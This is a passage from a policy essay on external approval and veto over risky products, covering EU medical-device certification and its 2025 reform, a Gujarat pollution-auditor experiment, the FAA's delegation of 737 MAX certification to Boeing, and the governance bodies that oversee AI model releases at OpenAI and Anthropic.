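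The regulation took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) states that very few notified bodies had been designated by then, which created bottlenecks. The number had reached 51 by December 2025, with 19 for laboratory and home tests, which have their own regulation. This number is only a rough guide to capacity, because the remaining bodies may have hired more people. Still, certification can take 13 to 18 months, according to *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

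The notified bodies caused only part of the delay. The Commission also blames unprepared manufacturers, and incomplete clinical evidence makes each review take longer. A reviewer who keeps sending back an inadequate file, as Kelsey did with Merrell's, is doing the job properly, but other applicants have to wait longer.

By early 2023 there was a real risk that hospitals would lose devices they depended on because no one had reviewed them yet. The EU therefore passed Regulation 2023/607, which lets older devices stay on sale under certain conditions until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Lawmakers have also postponed the deadlines for laboratory and home tests twice, and the last deadline is now the end of 2029.

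The numerical model shows why they had little choice. Suppose the strong reviewer has time for only 60 of the 100 proposals before the deadline. The other 40 contain 8 bad proposals and 32 good ones, and what happens to them depends on the default rule.

| What happens to the 40 nobody reviewed | Bad ones stopped | Good ones stopped | Veto pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go ahead | 9.6 | 4.8 | H > 0.5C |
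| They stay blocked | 17.6 | 36.8 | H > 2.1C |

Blocking by default stops more bad proposals than approving by default, but also nearly eight times as many good ones. Blocking the unreviewed 40 is worthwhile in itself only if a bad device does more than four times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That may well be true for breast implants, but it is much less likely for a device that keeps newborn babies alive and has no substitute.

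The 2023 extension let devices already on the market stay on sale by default, while new devices still have to wait for a certificate. This is sensible up to a point, because the existing devices have a record of use. But a record of use doesn't always show that a device is safe, since PIP's implants were on sale for about nine years before the recall.

The Commission has since evaluated the regulation, which made the EU's veto over medical devices stricter. It found that the benefits for patient safety "are materialising", but at high and often disproportionate cost. It reports that some devices have become harder to get, especially innovative ones and those for small groups of patients. It also concedes that gaps in the clinical evidence make it hard to show that the regulation is meeting its safety goals.

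### The reform now before the European Parliament

In December 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back the reviews. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. For medium-risk devices, they would check the documentation of one representative product, which might stand for a manufacturer's entire range. Some products, including reusable surgical instruments and some software, would move to a lower risk class. Olivér Várhelyi, the EU's health commissioner, complained that a screwdriver used with a pacemaker can fall into the same class as the pacemaker.

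The proposal would also reduce inspections. Notified bodies could replace visits with remote audits, and could audit a manufacturer every two years if there had been no safety problems. They would make unannounced visits only when they already had a reason to be suspicious. The Commission expects all the measures it could quantify to save more than €3 billion a year in total. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that the matter was urgent and there were no real alternatives.

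Some parts of the proposal would add capacity or improve oversight. It would simplify how states designate notified bodies, and teams that include experts from other countries would check on each body at least every two years. But most of the savings would come from less checking.

Most responses to the Commission's call for evidence came from the side that pays for certificates. Of 427 submissions, 199 came from companies and 61 from business associations, while five came from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission therefore heard a great deal about good products delayed by certification and rather little about bad products that certification had kept off the market, since a patient who never received a dangerous implant has no reason to write in about it. The complaints may still be right. The European Parliament and several governments had already asked for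 changes, and Andreas Glück, a liberal member of the Parliament, said that many devices had disappeared from the market because of bureaucracy, often without any safety problem.

Yeo (2026), in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*, reported in April that notified bodies saw a greater risk to public health in the reform, and TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' association, repeated the warning on 3 December. Notified bodies are not neutral, because they would lose work under the reform, but they have read more of the files than anyone else outside the manufacturers.

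The Parliament seems likely to support most of it. A member's draft report in July 2026 proposed more than 130 amendments, some to simplify the rules further and others to restore obligations, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*. The health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian report. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December and must then negotiate the final text with the member states' governments.

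The sequence took about fifteen years. A scandal led to a stricter veto, but the EU did not have enough reviewers to operate it. Good products were delayed, their makers and users complained, and politicians first postponed the veto and then began to weaken it. If the EU had built up the notified bodies before it raised the standards, it might have kept more of them. That would have been difficult, because private certifiers are reluctant to hire specialists for work that the law does not yet require.

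### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of this shows how much it matters that the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. The best evidence on that comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the state's pollution control board. The auditors had no veto. They only supplied information, and the board could fine or close a plant. But in the year before the experiment the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the sample, so an honest report could cost a plant a lot of money.

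Everybody involved thought the system was useless. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. By some accounts, a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably made up at least some of their readings. The rules already limited how many plants a team could audit and for how many years in a row, and let the board strike off dishonest auditors, but these safeguards had not helped much.

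The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put 233 into a reformed system at random and left 240 as they were. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
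- Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants outside the reform, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the ordinary auditors' reports were. The ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, which is where an auditor would put them to please a client without attracting attention. The colleges found 19% in that range.

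Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

| All pollutants | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really over the limit | 44% | 38% |
| Readings auditors reported as over the limit | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations reported | about 35% | about 86% |

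The last row is a rough calculation from the paper's averages, but it fits the numerical model surprisingly well. The ordinary auditors performed like the model's weak reviewer, who stops 30% of bad proposals, and the reformed ones like its strong reviewer, who stops 80%. It seems that the terms on which a reviewer works can turn a strong reviewer into a weak one, just as a capacity gap can.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms only with itself, the difference in what it reported under the two systems was about as large as it was across all firms. So the improvement did not come from replacing crooked auditors with honest ones. It also did not come from auditors having more money, since a firm could have spent that money on doing all its audits properly.

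### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those in the reformed system. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and this rise could also be due to chance. Pollution could fall without a similar rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants were so far over the limit that they could improve a lot and still break the law. For one common measure of water pollution, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and readings at plants whose waste got no further treatment averaged 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would bring that average down to about 148.

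The dirtiest plants responded most because the board treated them most harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of the actions it took over readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of those over readings above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, and better information changed behaviour only where the board was prepared to act on it.

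The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system strongly influenced the average, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think the high readings were genuine, because those plants already had bad records.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' clean-up spending.

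### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show which of four changes made auditors more honest: the random assignment, the central pool, the higher fixed fee or the repeat readings. Every plant in the reformed group got all four from the start, and there were too few plants to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone. If auditors get a good fee but nobody checks their work, they can invent the readings and keep the money, or pass some of it back to the plant. If somebody repeats the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. If the board assigns auditors at random but pays them too little, they cannot afford to take the measurements.

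The study gives some hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform. The bonus for accuracy began only at the start of the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after allowing for the trend. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump, though it is hard to think what. At plants outside the reform, auditors also became more accurate after somebody had recently repeated one of their readings. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

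They also cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which are mostly paid by the companies whose debt they rate. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies probably had more business at stake. This comes closer to testing the effect of payment alone, although the two agencies surely differed in other ways.

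The experiment lasted only two years, and plants might eventually have learned to bribe the engineering colleges too. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and the worst polluters had the most reason not to submit one. The result about false reports still held after the paper's main corrections for these missing audits.

A bigger difficulty is that judgments are harder to check than measurements such as pollution readings. A second team can stand at the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, and if the two readings repeatedly differ widely, the auditor is probably lying or incompetent. Somebody could test the gel in a breast implant in much the same way. But two honest certifiers might disagree about whether a clinical study of 200 patients is enough for a new heart valve, and a bonus for agreeing with the second opinion would mainly teach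 certifiers to guess that opinion. The same problem will come up wherever AI developers pay auditors to judge whether a model is safe.

Random assignment also needs several reviewers who could each do the job. The EU has 51 notified bodies, but many are not designated for every kind of device. Reviewers also need time to learn how a complicated product works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time. That would keep most of the benefit, because the firm still could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

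The EU's reform would adopt a little of the Gujarat system and move away from the rest. The Commission would gain the power to set notified bodies' fees, so certifiers could no longer compete on price, but manufacturers would still choose their certifiers and could favour lenient ones. Certifiers would need a cause to make a surprise visit, whereas the repeat readings in Gujarat were random, so an auditor could not avoid them by writing a report that looked normal. PIP's paperwork looked normal for years, and a certifier would have had no cause for a surprise visit unless someone had already compared the gel with the implants.

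## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that delegated its approval power

Unlike European makers of medical devices, American aircraft makers cannot choose who certifies their products. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, can certify a US airliner, and no airline may carry passengers in one without its certificate, so on paper the FAA's veto is complete. But the FAA handed most of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before certifying the plane in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

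### From application to first passenger

The fullest public account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In outline, certification works like this:

1. The company applies and submits certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules. The MAX eventually had 91.
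2. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. If a design raises an unusual question, its engineers write an issue paper.
3. The company carries out tests and safety assessments, which estimate how serious each possible failure would be. FAA pilots take part in the flight tests.
4. A separate FAA group decides how much training pilots will need.
5. If the design complies, the FAA issues a type certificate.
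6. Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The burden of proof is on the company, as it was on Merrell. But Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate for the 737, a design from 1967, rather than issue a new certificate. An amended design can be exempt from some newer requirements. The FAA let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, because Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

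### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than fifty years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system created in 2005, it authorises a whole company instead, and Boeing selected its own representatives, of whom it had about 1,500. They were supposed to judge designs on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid and supervised them. Their communication with the FAA's experts also went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to keep the experts from receiving too many enquiries.

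The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so there were more than sixty representatives per engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep approval of new or dangerous ones for itself. But to tell which were which, it relied heavily on Boeing's description of what each design did.

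### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS responded to only one of them on each flight.

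| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Does not hear of it |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system | Receives briefings that describe it this way |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asks whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Does not hear of it |
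| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS, and the chief technical pilot asks to remove it from the pilots' manual | The training group agrees, unaware of the new design |
| June 2016 | A test pilot struggles against repeated activations, but a review decides against a redesign | Does not hear of the concern |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits safety assessments that cover MCAS | Delegates the approval of both to Boeing |

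Boeing chose the wording because, according to the minutes from June 2013, emphasising that MCAS was new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan to use this wording. Boeing had committed itself to letting pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that this applied to internal use. The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate, and that some of the papers Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new.

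The first version of MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers approved this change, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA asking it to remove MCAS from the manual. The committee could not establish whether he knew of the new design.

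AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports an official finding that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes. Boeing replies that it told the FAA about the changes many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA's test pilots knew about the changes but did not tell the training group or the office that oversaw Boeing, and Boeing did not update the certification plans. Those two offices learned of the changes only after the first crash.

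The FAA had originally kept approval of the two safety assessments for itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it stamped the other "rejected" because some information needed correcting, but at the same time it let Boeing approve the corrected version, which gave Boeing the power to lift the FAA's veto.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than twenty times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

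Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and switch off the power to the stabiliser. The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight did this, but only because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit and worked out what was wrong.

### Why the veto did not stop it

The FAA mainly lacked information. No rule required Boeing to report the simulator result or its employees' doubts, and the FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, similarly concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Merrell's representative had not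 mentioned nerve damage to Frances Kelsey either, but she could read about it in a medical journal, whereas nobody outside Boeing could look up the simulator result.

The FAA was also short of expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. One FAA employee said in a later survey that meetings with Boeing felt like "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Even so, the panel believed that FAA engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have demanded an issue paper, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. If the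 panel is right, the existing staff could have found the flaw, though a larger staff might have asked more questions.

Pressure on the authorised representatives is harder to connect to MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general also found cases in which the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). But the emails about MCAS mostly show colleagues reassuring each other, and people who share an employer, a schedule and a set of assumptions can talk themselves out of a concern without anyone threatening them. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor also raised the repeated activations in 2016. Participants in a meeting decided that there was "no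 real requirement violation" and that pilots could cope. The engineer had no duty to tell the FAA about this and no easy way of doing so.

FAA managers deferred to Boeing in other disputes. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, thought that the MAX did not adequately protect its rudder cable from fragments of a failed engine. Managers certified it anyway, and the committee found no persuasive answer to the experts' objections. In February 2019 the office that oversaw Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. Boeing had already built about forty sets of wings without the foil, so upholding the rejection would have been expensive. One FAA official saw building the wings before approval as a way to game the system. The agency's head of aviation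 safety replied that Boeing had simply taken a financial risk.

Neither dispute was related to the two crashes, but they suggest that more information about MCAS might not have been enough, because Boeing could have appealed to managers who had overruled their own experts before.

### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work itself. A Boeing engineer testified that certifying the 787 had taken the FAA 200,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year per engineer, that would occupy all 24 engineers in the office for more than four years. Boeing's employees also know its aircraft better than any outsider can, and aviation regulators around the world delegate for the same reason. Without delegation, aircraft makers would probably face a queue like the one European device makers face, which would also delay safety improvements.

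Defenders also point to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total.

This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence for the way Boeing's representatives worked on the MAX. Much of the fall came while the FAA still appointed individual engineers itself, before it fully introduced the company-wide system in 2009. The figures also cover only US airlines, so they would not include either MAX crash. They mostly reflect aircraft that have been in service for years, whereas certifiers have to find the flaws in a new design before it enters service.

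In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to reduce delays by making full use of its power to delegate. The unions that represent FAA engineers and inspectors had warned in February 2017 against relying on a company with a strong financial incentive to find its own designs compliant. The unions had an interest in keeping the work for their members, but they described the problem accurately.

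The committee's senior Republicans drew milder conclusions than the Democrats, though the two parties agree on most of the facts. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, the Republicans stress that the FAA followed its process and that the fault lay in assumptions which it and Boeing now had to re-examine. The Democrats concluded that the rules were at fault, because an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

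### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress made it unlawful to put undue pressure on authorised representatives or give them conflicting work, and repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had encouraged delegation (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The reform also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, which addresses the MCAS failure more directly than the ban on pressure does.

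The penalties for pressure had been small. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases involving such pressure, and adds that the new law allows larger fines. By comparison, Lion Air's 2011 order with Boeing, mostly for MAXs, was worth $22 billion.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, as a milder version on Boeing's air force tanker already did. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the review before this clearance, despite worldwide attention. The tests measured how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, and the assumption about this reaction time had proved wrong in the crashes.

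The FAA had meanwhile taken back some of the work. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing when the plane left the factory. The FAA was issuing the certificates for new MAXs itself by then, but this was not enough to catch the mistake, because an inspector who looks at a finished aircraft cannot see behind its wall panels. Similarly, a Liberian controller who signed only the cheque could not stop the purchase.

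After that accident the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month. Enforcing this cap takes much less engineering knowledge than judging flight software, because the FAA only has to count aircraft. The cap also costs Boeing money every month until the agency is satisfied, which gives the company a reason to supply evidence. In October 2025 the FAA raised the cap to 42. A few weeks earlier it had returned part of the certificate work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

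That will help only if the inspectors know what to look for. A later audit by the inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production limited its ability to find and resolve problems, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of the 14 recommendations from its earlier audit of the MAX's certification as still open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs like the 737.

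## Checks on AI releases that companies have accepted by agreement

Boeing's employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX, but Boeing still needed the FAA's certificate. AI developers also do most of their own checking, but unless a government intervenes, they can usually release a model without anyone else's agreement. The exceptions come from promises a few companies have made to business partners, state officials or the public.

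### How a developer decides to release a model

Most leading AI developers have published a policy on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

OpenAI's process has roughly four steps:

1. Staff test whether the model has reached a capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
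2. If it has, staff add safeguards and test those too. OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until the safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently. At the next threshold, "Critical", it needs safeguards even while the model is still in development.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, reviews the risks and the safeguards. It then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments.
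4. The leaders decide. Under OpenAI's original plan, the board could reverse their decision, according to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. But the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

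The developer also decides which releases need the full process. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's policy focuses on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and pose risks its existing safeguards do not cover. This avoids much unnecessary work on small updates. However, a developer could describe a significant new model as a small update, just as Boeing avoided close attention to MCAS by describing it as an addition to an existing system.

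Launch dates put pressure on internal reviewers. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* describes a safety team that had less than a week for its tests. An OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners. Merrell also pressed Frances Kelsey to finish before Christmas, but she worked for the FDA, not for Merrell.

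### Who else has a say

Four arrangements give, or once gave, someone other than the developer's managers a formal role.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the members | Power over a release | What they see | Who can remove or overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | Clears systems beforehand | Systems that the companies submit | The two companies |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Can halt it or demand safeguards | OpenAI's own safety work | The nonprofit's board |
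| Panel on artificial general intelligence | The companies did not say | None | The companies did not say | The companies, by changing their contract |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | None directly, but it elects most of the board | Advance notice of some major actions | The founders and employees, acting together |

### The joint board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

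OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In theory, each company could check the other. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold products built on OpenAI's models, so although it was outside OpenAI, it shared OpenAI's interest in releasing them.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. The investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

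If the account is right, Microsoft clearly circumvented the check. It already had the model and ran the search engine, so it could start the test without OpenAI doing anything. The manager of Liberia's main airport got round his controller in much the same way.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power and could do little to punish it, so the agreement was not self-enforcing in Krasner's sense.

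### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board once had far more power than a veto. Its directors belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and they had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board reversed its decision within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

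Fortune compares this structure with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which its parent company Unilever could not easily remove. In the dispute over one of the board's decisions, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Investors in an AI company would worry about a similar sovereignty cost, meaning the harm a company can suffer when it gives up control over a decision.

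OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major releases. OpenAI's parent was a charity, so when the company restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object. The resulting agreements strengthened the committee. Under them, it belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

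This is a real veto, and of the four arrangements it comes closest to what advocates of outside auditing want. It is much less clear that the committee is outside OpenAI. Its members are directors of the nonprofit, most of whom also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect. The nonprofit also owned about a quarter of the company at that time, so it stood to gain when OpenAI's products sold well. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is more independent than the others because he does not sit on the company's board.

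The attorneys general are outsiders, but they do not review models or choose the committee's members. Their role is to make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly. The court had a similar role for the Teamsters' officers, but a judge could give orders in a case that was already open, whereas an attorney general would first have to decide to start one.

The committee probably also lacks the capacity to assess models itself. It had four members in late 2025, all with other jobs, and they depend on OpenAI's staff to tell them what a model can do. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers and still did not learn how MCAS had changed.

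Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has improved several releases in private or approved everything. Ukraine's foreign experts, by contrast, reject candidates by name, so anyone can count and debate their vetoes.

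### The panel on artificial general intelligence

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research, so Microsoft wanted protection against a premature one.

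The panel could therefore veto only a declaration of AGI. OpenAI could have sold the same model whether or not the panel called it AGI.

The panel has probably lost even this role and now appears to have nothing important to decide, because the companies revised their deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

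Anthropic's trust elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and have no direct power over releases. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them.

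The power to appoint directors is greater than a veto, but it works slowly. A company can release a model in an afternoon, while finding and electing new directors takes weeks at least.

In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, four of them for the trust's directors, but one of those four had been empty since May. The vacancy left the trust without a majority of the votes. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three had voted against, he could normally have settled the matter himself.

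The trustees are independent in some important ways. They choose their own successors, and investors cannot vote them out. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. A fifth seat was empty.

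None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Safety expertise matters less for the trustees than it would for an auditor, because they only have to recognise people who can judge a model. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he does have experience of waiting for a regulator's approval.

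According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors, but the requirement does not give them a general right to see safety tests before a release.

An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The filing gives some of those details. Ordinary shareholders will have at most 49.9% of the vote on general matters, and the seven co-founders will control the rest through a single special share. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

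So the trust is well protected from investors who want faster releases but has little protection from the people who build and release the models. That may be reasonable if investors are the main danger. But if a veto exists to stop insiders who are too confident about their own work, those insiders should not hold the override. At OpenAI in 2023, almost all the employees sided with the chief executive.

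Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to defensive security work at around 40 organisations. No outsider had ordered this, and it cost Anthropic sales. It is good evidence that a developer can restrain itself, but it doesn't show whether the trust would have stepped in if Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos to everyone.

### Outside testers without a veto

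Developers have been much readier to let outsiders test their models than to let them block a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sets out the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Their work can "complement" internal safety processes but does not replace them. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessment goes, and the result is a recommendation that does not bind them.

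The Forum argues that internal teams know their own systems best. The same argument supported delegating work to Boeing's engineers, who did know their own systems best. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, that no technical standards exist for the tests, and that assessors often struggle to get a near-identical version of the model and the exact original prompts. A veto would not fix any of these problems, and some of them would matter more if a release depended on the result.

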